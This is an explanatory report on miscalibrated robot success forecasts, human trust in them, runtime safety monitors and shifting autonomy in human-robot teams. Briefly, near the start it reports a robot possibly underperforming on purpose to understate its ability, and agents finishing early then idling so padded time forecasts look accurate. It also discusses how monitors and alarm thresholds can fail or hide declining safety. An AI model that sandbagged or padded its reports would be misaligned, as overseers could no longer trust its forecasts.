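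Understatement is harder to disprove than overstatement. Sobel gives the example of a pianist who can show how well they play but can't prove that they play no better, because the listener may suspect them of playing badly on purpose. Likewise, a robot can prove that it is able to cross rubble by crossing it, but stopping in front of the rubble or making a poor attempt doesn't prove that it is unable to.

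### A procedure for supervisors

A supervisor can deal with most of these problems by keeping a good log and checking it in the right order:

1. **Log every forecast before deciding.** Record the conditions, the software version, the decision and the outcome, and leave the outcome blank if the robot turned back. For time forecasts, note when the robot finished the work, not just when it stopped. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set time, and in 14 of 158 reviewed runs, Astra appeared to finish early and then simply waited. A robot that did this could make a padded time forecast look accurate.
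2. **Check the ranking.** Group the missions by report and see whether success rates rise from group to group. If they don't after a reasonable number of missions, ignore the reports and use the success rate of similar missions.
3. **Check the level.** If the ranking holds, find the value of *b* that makes the corrected chances add up to the actual number of successes. Suppose 10 missions with a 50% report and 10 with an 80% report produced 17 successes. The reports predicted 13, and tripling the odds predicts 16.7, so a factor of 3 is about right.
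4. **Correct the next forecast and decide.** Compare the corrected chance with the break-even chance for that mission, which changes if the robot or the inspection is worth more than usual.
5. **Keep testing.** Let the robot continue on a few randomly chosen missions just below the break-even point, if the team can afford to lose them.
6. **Start checking again after any change.** This includes new software, sensors or types of building, and any change in who benefits from the forecast.

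A supervisor needs to check the ranking before the level because a correction can make even a useless forecast look good, as it did for Gemini in Yang and colleagues' test.

### When not to correct

A supervisor can learn little about rare catastrophes from a log of ordinary missions. Suppose the robot reports a 1% chance of igniting a gas leak, which would lose 1,000 points, while a safe inspection gains 10. Continuing loses 0.1 points on average, so the supervisor should turn back. If the robot overstates the odds of an explosion threefold, the true chance is 0.34% and continuing gains 6.6 points on average. But a hundred missions without an explosion would be only about twice as likely if the robot overstated the odds this much as they would be if its forecasts were accurate. That is weak evidence for a correction that reverses the decision, so the supervisor should leave the forecast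 alone and look for a better way to measure the gas.

New conditions are another reason to wait before correcting the robot's forecasts. The supervisor may have learned to triple the odds in ordinary buildings, where the robot was pessimistic because its engineers had tuned it on collapsed ones. In a collapsed building, a 50% forecast may be accurate, but the supervisor would correct it to 75%, send the robot in and lose 5 points on average. Until the supervisor has seen outcomes from the new conditions, it is safer to use the uncorrected forecast and treat the first few missions as a trial.

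The supervisor should also find out whether someone has already corrected the forecast. Suppose a software update triples the odds before the robot reports them. For a building with a true chance of 43%, the robot used to report 20% and now reports 43%. A supervisor who still triples the odds gets 69%, just above the break-even point, and sends the robot on a mission that loses 7 points on average. Manufacturers could prevent this by showing the raw forecast next to the corrected one.

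## How do people respond to pessimistic and unreliable forecasts?

People tend to take a machine's forecasts at face value, even when the forecasts are too low or random. Telling them that a machine is underconfident helps little, because many then trust its answers less as well. They can learn to correct for the bias by themselves, but in the experiment that showed this, participants saw the outcome of every forecast within seconds.

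### Following the forecast

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 people each supervised a simulated robot online. The robot had to cross a grid without falling into a crater, and participants could let it drive, steer it themselves or abort the task. The map showed obstacles only near the robot, so the robot's forecast was the main early clue to what lay ahead.

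Some participants saw the confidence grade the robot had calculated from its simulations. Others saw a random grade, which made the forecast completely unreliable. No participant knew which kind they were seeing. All participants also did some tasks without a forecast.

Teams failed less often with the real forecasts than with none. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a forecast, so some of the avoided failures were probably tasks they gave up on. The paper calls the effect moderate, with a strength of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the test statistic (19.8 over 904 tasks) corresponds to only about 0.15, which is usually considered small.

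After a report of "bad" or "very bad", participants did more of the driving themselves, and they tended to follow the reports whether or not these were accurate. Following an inaccurate report could lose them points. A success earned up to 5 points and an aborted task earned 2, so aborting made sense only if the chance of success was below 40%. Someone who aborted a task with a 90% chance of success because of a random "very bad" lost an average of 2.5 points. The paper doesn't test whether random forecasts were worse overall than no forecasts.

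Real forecasts had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the robot, while good driving raised their reported trust by at least one standard deviation. The researchers suggest that their questionnaire, which covers performance, may not have measured trust in the robot's judgement of itself.

In another experiment, better forecasts did raise trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time and got help from a human partner when their confidence was low. One classifier's confidence scores clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, while the other's overlapped. With the first classifier, trust was about 40% higher and the team performed about 5% better. Participants saw the classifier's answer and confidence after each of 50 images and then rated their trust, so they had many chances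 to notice a bad forecast. In the robot experiment, each person did only about eight tasks, some of them without a forecast. But the classifier study had just eight participants in each of its two rounds, so the 40% is a rough estimate.

In a later study, 21 people worked with a real ground robot that updated its forecast as it explored. The project page for *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes the study's aims but not its results.

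### When the machine understates its chances

Random forecasts are an extreme case. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts that were consistently too low or too high. In the online study, 126 people judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo, they chose a city, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. They did this for ten practice photos and 30 more, and were never told the right answers.

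The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of participants whose AI was underconfident noticed this. Most thought its confidence was about right.

Participants had little chance of noticing. Without feedback, they could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and people who did the task alone were right about 65% of the time. If a participant and the AI made mistakes independently, they would agree on only about 51% of the photos. A participant who assumed their own answers were right would then conclude that an AI claiming 60% was slightly overconfident.

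In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants beforehand whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also received feedback on each practice photo, but not on the 30 that followed.

| Average stated confidence | Told about calibration? | Disuse | Misuse | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 83% | 30% | 6.5 points |
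| 70% | No | 73% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 73% | 41% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 80% | 32% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 73% | 29% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 80% | 32% | 8.0 points |

Disuse was high even with the well-calibrated AI, so the differences between groups are more informative than the levels. Understating the AI's confidence by 10 points eliminated nearly half the team's benefit from having an AI. The effect was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such a small change in displayed confidence.

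A small change can matter this much when the human and the AI are about equally good. Someone who is 65% sure of their own answer should keep it if the AI's stated 60% confidence in a different answer is accurate, but switch if the AI is actually right 70% of the time at that stated confidence.

With the researchers' help, 76% of participants correctly described the AI as underconfident, though this mostly shows that they remembered what they had read. Disuse barely changed. Trust in the AI's answers fell by about two-thirds of a standard deviation compared with the first experiment, although the answers were just as accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by social rules and take low confidence as a sign of low skill.

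The warning about overconfidence had a similar side effect. It reduced misuse from 41% to 32% but increased disuse from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed.

Participants also had to work out the correction themselves. The message's example was an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual bias. A display that showed 70% instead of 60% would remove this step, but neither experiment tested one.

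### Learning from outcomes

People did much better when they could see how each forecast turned out. Li and Steyvers showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants had to say whether the AI was right, and they learned the answer immediately. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

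The AI was right half the time. In the underconfident version, its confidence was typically about 50% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, so participants had to learn to believe it whenever its confidence was above about 25%. In the reversed version, higher confidence meant it was more likely to be wrong.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
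| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people judged the underconfident AI as accurately as the unbiased one. People had more trouble when the AI's confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people convert the AI's confidence into their own estimate. It uses the same formula as recalibration, but *b* now stands for a person's baseline trust in the AI and *a* for how much weight they give to differences in its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was:

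new *b* = *b* + learning rate × (outcome − estimate)

new *a* = *a* + learning rate × (outcome − estimate) × logit(stated confidence)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rates differ between *a* and *b*, and between right and wrong answers.

At the start, participants with the underconfident AI had a *b* of 0.57, so they treated a stated 50% as about 64%. If the AI reports 50% and turns out to be right, the surprise is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. With the estimated learning rate for this case, 0.51, *b* rises to about 0.75, and the person will treat the next 50% as 68%. *a* stays the same because the logit of 50% is zero. After 50 trials, *b* had reached about 2.5, so participants treated a stated 50% as 92%.

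In the reversed group, those who failed to learn ended with an *a* of almost exactly zero. They had stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign but hadn't learned that it was a bad one. In effect, they treated the forecast as unreliable when it was informative but reversed.

### Why did people learn in one experiment and not the other?

The most obvious difference is feedback. Participants who judged city photos saw no outcomes in the first experiment and at most ten in the second. Ten outcomes are too few to reliably distinguish a stated 60% from an actual 70%, because it takes about 96 for that gap to equal two standard errors.

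Fifty trials were enough in the dot experiment because the AI was almost always more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Its discrimination between right and wrong answers works out at 99.8% from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used. In the underconfident version, an answer with a stated confidence of 20% had about a 4% chance of being right, and one with 30% had a 77% chance, so participants only had to find the cut-off between them.

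Robots' forecasts are much less clear. In the household tests described earlier, the discrimination of the eight language models' initial forecasts averaged 78%. If the AI's confidence scores in the dot experiment had discriminated only that well, with the same bell-shaped pattern, even someone who interpreted them perfectly could have been right only about 71% of the time. Participants started at 62%, so they would have had little room to improve, and chance would have obscured much of any progress.

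People in the photo task also had an opinion of their own to defend, whereas people in the dot experiment had only the AI to go on. Li and Steyvers mention this as a limitation.

A robot's supervisor has an even harder job than the participants in either experiment. The dot experiment took about nine minutes, but fifty 20-minute inspections would take almost 17 hours of robot time. A supervisor who turns a robot back also usually doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded, whereas participants saw the outcome even when they had judged the AI to be wrong. The building, the software and the robot's condition may all change before the supervisor has seen 50 outcomes.

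Supervisors could narrow the gap by practising on recordings of completed missions, judging each forecast and then immediately seeing the result. Li and Steyvers tested people in a single session, so it is unclear how long the effects of this training would last or whether they would carry over to a different robot.

### False alarms

When a forecast triggers the contingency plan, a pessimistic robot raises many false alarms, while an optimistic one tends to miss real trouble.

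*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared these two kinds of error. In the experiment, 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the trials. Some students had no alarm to help them, some had a perfect alarm, and some had an alarm that was wrong in 40% of trials. These errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another, and the researchers told the students which kind to expect.

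| Alarm | Ability to detect failures (higher is better) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse than students with no alarm. They still responded to 93% of the real failures, but more slowly, probably because they checked the gauge first. Checking made sense, since only 40 of the 72 alarms were real. The false alarms also hurt their performance on the joystick task, even in the seconds before any alarm could sound, so the students had apparently started to watch the gauge all the time. An alarm that often missed failures also made people watch the gauge, but they still responded quickly when it sounded.

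The differences between the two faulty alarms were very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations for detection and 1.4 for response time. With only seven or eight students in each group, the true differences could be much smaller. The alarms also made far more errors than those in the researchers' earlier experiments. The gauge was hard to read, so checking the alarms took effort, and students wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

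One explanation for the result is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. However, Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, cite evidence that false alarms can cause more disuse than misses even when both are equally noticeable. If they are right about this earlier research, noticeability can't fully explain the result.

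The effect on the other task may matter most to a supervisor of six robots. A robot that keeps sending unnecessary help requests takes attention away from the other five, even between requests.

### Crying wolf about icy roads

Weather forecasters worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore warnings after too many false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this with students who decided whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

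A computer aid recommended salting whenever the chance of a freeze reached a threshold that differed between groups. The number of missed freezes in the table can be calculated from the other figures, since it froze on 18 nights. The last two columns are averages for the 354 students in the analysis, leaving out a group that had no aid.

| Threshold for recommending salt | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust (1–6) | Expected cost per night |
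|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Students trusted the aid least and made the worst decisions when it gave the most false alarms. Cost differed by about 0.6 standard deviations between the 10% and 30% thresholds, and trust differed by just under 0.5 between the 10% and 40% thresholds. Students followed the advice most closely at the two middle thresholds.

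Showing the probability of freezing next to the advice helped more than reducing false alarms. It lowered the expected cost by about $50 a night, or nearly 0.8 standard deviations. When the aid used the best threshold, 20%, showing the probability also made students more likely to follow the advice. Raising that threshold to 30% made no significant difference for students who saw only the advice. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the study, draws the same conclusion. But the false alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a much lower rate.

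Even the ideal threshold produced false alarms 64% of the time, because missing a freeze cost five times as much as salting. A robot's sensible retreats can look like false alarms for the same reason. A supervisor might hear that the inspection robot would have succeeded in most of the missions it forecast at 60%, and conclude that it is too pessimistic. But the robot retreated from those missions because 60% is below the 67% threshold. Showing the supervisor the forecast and the threshold together would make the reason clear.

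Evidence from real disasters is mixed. According to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), warnings become less effective over time when a hazard has many false alarms. But LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricane evacuations suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. He also cites research on car warning systems that links knowing the cause of a false alarm with greater tolerance of it. A robot that turned back because of dust on its camera should therefore give its supervisor that reason.

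### How trust changes during a mission

Supervisors differ in how quickly they lose and regain trust. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants adjusted how widely the robots spread out, solved subtraction problems as a second task, and reported whenever their trust went up or down.

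The researchers modelled trust at each moment as a weighted sum of previous trust and the robots' recent performance, plus a constant. The weights could differ depending on whether the search was going better or worse than expected. They then sorted participants into three groups by how long their trust persisted in good and bad periods:

- 59% had roughly symmetric trust, which the researchers call "ambivalent".
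- 33% were "pessimistic", meaning quick to lose trust and slow to regain it.
- 8% were "optimistic", meaning quick to gain trust and slow to lose it.

These labels describe the supervisors, not the robots' forecasts, which weren't part of the experiment. The percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic group probably had only four people. Even in the symmetric group, bad performance affected trust almost three times as strongly as good performance in the fitted model. The model also implies that better performance slightly reduced the pessimistic group's trust, which is implausible and suggests that the estimates are noisy.

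Losing trust faster than gaining it can be reasonable. Suppose a supervisor's trust rises by 5 points after each success and falls by 10 after each failure. On average, it rises only if the robot succeeds more than 67% of the time, which is also the break-even point in the inspection example, where a lost robot costs twice as much as a finished inspection is worth. But trust can take many missions to recover from an unlucky start, and a supervisor who stops using the robot won't see the successes needed to rebuild it.

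People who don't trust a robot may ignore its forecasts even when they are accurate. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients with help from a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each case. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers didn't assign trust levels at random, so some of the difference may be due to which doctors had low trust rather than to the low trust itself.

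The AI then explained why its answer might be right when a doctor's trust was low, and why it might be wrong when trust was high. Across this task and a set of science questions, these explanations reduced misuse and disuse by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause reduced misuse but not disuse. This suggests that a pessimistic robot's supervisor needs a reason to believe the corrected forecast, such as the robot's record on similar missions, and not just more time to think.

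### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that a team aim for enough trust to do the task at hand, which they call "trust satisficing". How much is enough changes with the situation. Many other studies treat more trust as better or try to repair trust after a mistake.

If trust is too low for a task, the team can raise it, for example by explaining the robot's behaviour, or change the task so that it requires less trust. The supervisor could steer the inspection robot over the rubble by hand and let it drive itself again on the other side. Sending a robot cheap enough to risk at a 50% chance of success also reduces the trust required, because the supervisor doesn't have to decide whether a 50% forecast is accurate or pessimistic. The team should also reduce trust when a robot is becoming a poor match for its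 task.

This is more practical than trying to make every supervisor trust every robot, but Webb and Hunt present it as an outline, not a tested system. It also requires the team to know how much the supervisor trusts the robot, and a single rating may not be enough. Xie, Bodala and colleagues, in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked 400 people whether they would let a simulated drone carry out various missions. Besides overall trust, their decisions depended on what they thought the drone could do and how much risk they expected it to take. A supervisor might completely trust a robot's ability to drive and still recall it because it seems reckless.

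Measuring trust during a mission is also difficult, because frequent questionnaires would interrupt the work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people used the AI's advice, but couldn't accurately predict when it was especially high or low. The model in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* did much better, with a typical error of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. However, participants could see their previous ratings, which probably kept the ratings steady, and the model received feedback after every image on whether the classifier had been right. That feedback usually isn't available to a robot's software until the mission ends.

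## How does the quality of the forecast change who should hold the plan?

If a robot's forecasts are wrong in a consistent, known way, the team can keep the same plan holder and adjust the trigger level. If the forecasts are unreliable, no trigger level will help, and the decision should rest on something else, such as a simple safety monitor or a supervisor who has time to look.

### Four ways to go wrong

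In the inspection example, continuing is worthwhile above a 67% chance of success. Suppose the team takes the robot's reports at face value and sets the trigger at 67%. If the robot holds the plan, it turns back by itself whenever it reports a lower chance. If the supervisor holds the plan, the robot only calls the supervisor, who decides whether to continue.

| | Robot turns back by itself | Low report calls the supervisor |
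|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic forecast | The robot abandons good missions, and nobody learns how they would have ended | The supervisor gets needless calls and may start to ignore them |
| Optimistic forecast | The robot continues into danger, and the supervisor finds out when it is lost | No call comes, so the supervisor's judgement goes unused |

The pessimistic robot again states a third of the true odds, so it reports a 67% chance (odds of 2) only when the true chance is 86% (odds of 6). If it holds the trigger, it abandons every mission with a true chance between 67% and 86%, and loses up to 5.7 points each time. An optimistic robot that states three times the true odds reports 67% when the true chance is 40%, so it continues on missions with chances as low as 40%, and loses up to 8 points on average.

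When the supervisor holds the trigger, these losses become a problem of attention. Suppose six robots each decide every ten minutes whether to go on, their true chances of success are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and each call takes the supervisor two minutes. With accurate forecasts, the robots make 12 calls an hour, which take 24 minutes. Pessimistic robots make about 26 calls, which take 51 minutes, and more than half are unnecessary. Optimistic robots make no calls, although they should make 12 an hour.

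Forecast quality therefore affects how many robots one person can supervise. A supervisor who can spend half of each hour on calls could look after seven robots with accurate forecasts but only three with pessimistic ones.

### Moving the trigger

Both biases have the same cheap remedy, which is to apply the correction formula to the trigger instead of the forecast. If the stated odds are *k* times the true odds, the robot should turn back when its stated odds are below

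*k* × *C*/*V*,

where *C* is the cost of losing the robot and *V* is the value of success. For the pessimistic robot, *k* is 1/3, so the trigger is at odds of 2/3, or a report of 40%. For the optimistic robot it is at odds of 6, or 86%. The robot itself stays the same, and either holder can use the new trigger. The trigger has to move again if the stakes change. If the pessimistic robot carries a gas sensor that raises the cost of losing it to 40 points, it should turn back below 57%.

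With an unreliable forecast, any trigger only decides how many missions the robot abandons, not which ones.

### One mission or many

A team using an unfamiliar robot may not know which way its forecasts err. Suppose the supervisor thinks the robot's stated odds are equally likely to be one third or three times the true odds. If the robot reports 67%, the true probability is then either 86% or 40%, which averages 63%, so the robot should turn back. It should continue only if it reports at least 71%.

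This is one reason for a cautious default on a single mission. Another is that a robot that turns back unnecessarily can usually go in again later, while a crushed robot can't. Optimism also loses more points than pessimism if missions of every difficulty are equally common. With true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the trigger at 67%, the optimistic robot scores an average of 1.07 points per mission less than an accurate one, and the pessimistic robot scores 0.54 less.

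Over many missions, though, frequent small losses can add up to more than rare large ones. Suppose 90 out of 100 missions have an 80% chance of success and the other 10 have a 50% chance. The pessimistic robot reports 57% for the easier missions and turns back, which loses 90 × 4 = 360 points. The optimistic robot reports 75% for the harder ones and goes in, which loses only 10 × 5 = 50 points. A cautious default that makes sense for a single mission can therefore lose more points than an optimistic one over a hundred missions.

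### When the plan and the forecast share an error

Moving the trigger assumes that only the forecast is wrong. In many robots, one model of the world produces both the plan and the forecast, so a single error can make both wrong. The robot in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, for example, plans with its world model, then simulates the plan in a world model to forecast the outcome. If such a model leaves out a hole in the floor, the planner may choose a route across it, and the predicted chance of success will still be high.

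A shared model can also produce overly optimistic forecasts even when its errors average zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model overrates. Suppose the robot compares five routes that each have a 60% chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The highest of the five estimates will average about 72%. The robot goes in, although every route loses 2 points on average. A second model with independent errors would rate the chosen route at 60% on average.

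A safeguard helps less if it depends on the same model or sensor as the system it checks. Suppose the planner and a monitor each miss a weak floor in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 1% of cases. If errors in a shared map cause half of each system's misses, both miss it in about 5%. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

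A supervisor who sees only the robot's map shares its errors. Letting the supervisor trigger the contingency plan adds an independent check only if they have another source of information, such as the raw camera picture or a second robot's view.

### A separate monitor

Engineers often deal with shared errors by letting a separate, simpler monitor trigger the fallback. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions of this approach. In one of them, the Simplex architecture, a complex main controller normally drives and a simple backup controller takes over in danger. The monitor ignores the forecast for the whole task and repeats a much narrower check many times a second:

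1. The main controller proposes a movement.
2. The monitor predicts where that movement would take the robot.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe from there.
4. If so, the robot makes the movement. If not, the backup takes over.

In May 2016, a system of this kind saved an F-16 student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover, and at about the third call the system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a human, and the machine held the contingency plan because nobody else could have carried it out in time.

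The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the safety system again each time they improve the planner. But the monitor protects only against dangers that its designers can define and its sensors can measure. It can stop the inspection robot at the edge of a hole, but it can't determine whether the ceiling will hold for another hour. The robot must also be in a state from which the backup can recover.

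Even a successful fallback may leave the mission unfinished. A robot that stops safely in front of a hole still needs someone to find another route, so the monitor takes over only part of the contingency plan.

### Why monitors switch too early

A monitor makes forecasts too, and its designers usually make them pessimistic. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If the designers allow for dust by assuming half the braking force, the monitor will start braking 2 metres from every hole. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to add a further margin, in which designers shrink the region from which the backup is assumed to be able to recover, based on how quickly the robot's state can change between checks.

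Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how far ahead a monitor has to look. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers deliberately introduced faults. In an idealised simulation, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. On the real robot, the results were very different:

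| Look-ahead | Largest deviation from the path, across test set-ups |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4–11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.3–2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | Up to 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | Up to 0.7 m |

Only the longest look-ahead kept the robot within the limit in every set-up, but it made the robot switch to the backup sooner, which left the main controller less room. With a half-second look-ahead, the robot always stayed within the limit when it had a single backup controller, but broke it three times when it could choose between two. In the idealised simulation, a second backup had let the main controller stray slightly further before the monitor stepped in. The researchers introduced only 5 to 10 faults per set-up, so these tests can't show how often rare failures would occur.

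Switching early can make users lose trust in a monitor. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn off the F-16's collision-avoidance system. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late. They ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions, because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off.

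A team whose monitor often interrupts good missions can make it less sensitive, but needs evidence that the interruptions were unnecessary. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that it never does in the traditional Simplex design. If it regains control the moment the danger passes, the robot may switch back and forth between controllers at the boundary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes keeping the backup in control for a minimum time, long enough for the robot to stabilise. The F-16's system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

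### A monitor changes the trigger

A monitor makes forecast errors less dangerous and changes the best trigger. Suppose it saves the inspection robot in half of the missions that would otherwise have lost it, and that these missions then score 0 instead of −20. A failure now loses 10 points on average, and the break-even chance of success falls from 67% to 50%. The optimistic robot's worst mission, with a true chance of success of 40%, loses 2 points on average instead of 8.

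Leaving the pessimistic robot's trigger at 67% loses more points once the team installs a monitor. The robot still turns back from every mission with a true chance of success below 86%, but the monitor makes those above 50% worth doing. Abandoning a mission between those two figures loses up to 7.1 points, so the team misses part of the monitor's benefit.

These figures are for a monitor that never interrupts a mission that would have succeeded. At an 80% chance of success, a mission is worth 4 points without the monitor and 6 with it. The monitor is still worthwhile if it interrupts fewer than a quarter of the missions that would have succeeded.

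### Arrangements that follow the record

A team learns more about its robot with every mission, so it can change who holds the plan over time. Baber and colleagues propose this in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024). Each team member has a score for how well it understands its situation and acts on it, and moves up or down the ladder as the score changes. The team reassigns jobs accordingly, taking into account each member's capability, predictability and integrity.

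At the lowest level of autonomy, the supervisor might steer the inspection robot over rubble. At the next level, the robot would need the supervisor's consent to act. Above that, it could act unless the supervisor vetoed its decision, and at the highest level it would decide alone. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) describes a similar scheme, in which robots with higher trust scores get more complex tasks and the rest get simpler tasks or closer monitoring.

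The rule for moving between rungs implicitly sets a success rate that the robot must exceed to climb. A robot that moves up after five successes in a row and down after every failure will tend to climb only if it succeeds more than 87% of the time, even though it is worth sending in above 67%. Requiring only two successes in a row would lower the threshold to 71%, but the robot would change rungs much more often, and the supervisor would have to keep track of who decides what.

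The score should be based on outcomes rather than the robot's own forecasts or the supervisor's feelings. A pessimistic robot may be capable and predictable, but it would stay on the lowest rung if its own forecasts determined its place. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) objects to simply matching autonomy to human trust, because low trust can lead to disuse or micromanagement and add to everyone's workload.

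Teams should also consider the stakes, even when a robot has a good record. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams decide before a mission begins at what points the level of autonomy will change. They would allow full autonomy for a slow rover mapping an empty building, but not for an unreliable drone near civilians. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent should still respect the limits its user has chosen as it gains autonomy.

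The ladder is still more of an idea than a tested method. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) calls it a metaphor for how trust changes during a mission.

### Handing over a decision more than once

Control can also move within a single decision. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) argue for planning a sequence of steps rather than making one irrevocable choice between asking a person and acting alone. The person may never answer, and a machine that acts too soon may decide badly. The sequence can include steps that give the person more time to answer. The inspection robot might ask its supervisor, back away from rising water while it waits, ask again, and then leave the building if there is still no answer.

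Their software assistants used such sequences for over six months in a research group. One of their jobs was to decide whether to reschedule a meeting when someone was late. The assistants made thousands of decisions about when to act and when to ask. Mistakes about meetings are much less serious than those in a collapsing building, but both settings have the problem of people not answering.

How long the robot should wait for the supervisor depends on the forecast. Suppose an answer would raise the average score by 3 points, and each minute of waiting lowers it by 0.5. If there is a 30% chance of an answer in the next minute, the robot should wait, because the expected gain of 0.9 points exceeds the loss. If a backlog like the one in the San Francisco blackout cuts that chance to 10%, the expected gain is only 0.3, and the robot should act. An answer improves the score more when the forecast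 is unreliable, because the supervisor then adds information the robot lacks. With a well-corrected forecast, the robot may have little reason to ask.

### Who is in charge?

An arrangement that changes during a mission can leave people unsure who is in control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested a system in which either the operator or the software could switch between manual and autonomous driving. In simulation, it improved navigation and reduced the operator's workload compared with a system that only the operator could switch. With a real robot, the operator and the software conflicted over control.

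Part of the difficulty was that the software decided when to switch control mainly by how well the robot was performing, using only a simple model of the context. Such software might take over from an operator who has slowed down on purpose to look at a crack. A fixed rule about who gets control would keep the operator and the software from endlessly taking it back from each other, but the Toulouse experiment showed that the operator also has to know that the switch has happened.

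Handovers also tend to come just as the robot gets into trouble, because a falling forecast triggers them. Suppose rising water reduces a robot's chance of success from 90% by 5 percentage points a minute, and the robot calls its supervisor when its forecast falls to 67%. With an accurate forecast, the call comes after nearly 5 minutes. The pessimistic robot calls after less than 1 minute, and the optimistic one after 10 minutes, when the true chance is down to 40%. A pessimistic forecast wastes some of the supervisor's time but leaves more time to decide. If the supervisor needs several minutes to understand the situation, the robot should carry out a safe fallback before handing over.

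### How many robots can one person supervise?

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated search in which teams scored best with four to six robots per person. With eight, they lost more robots, although participants could have left two of the eight outside.

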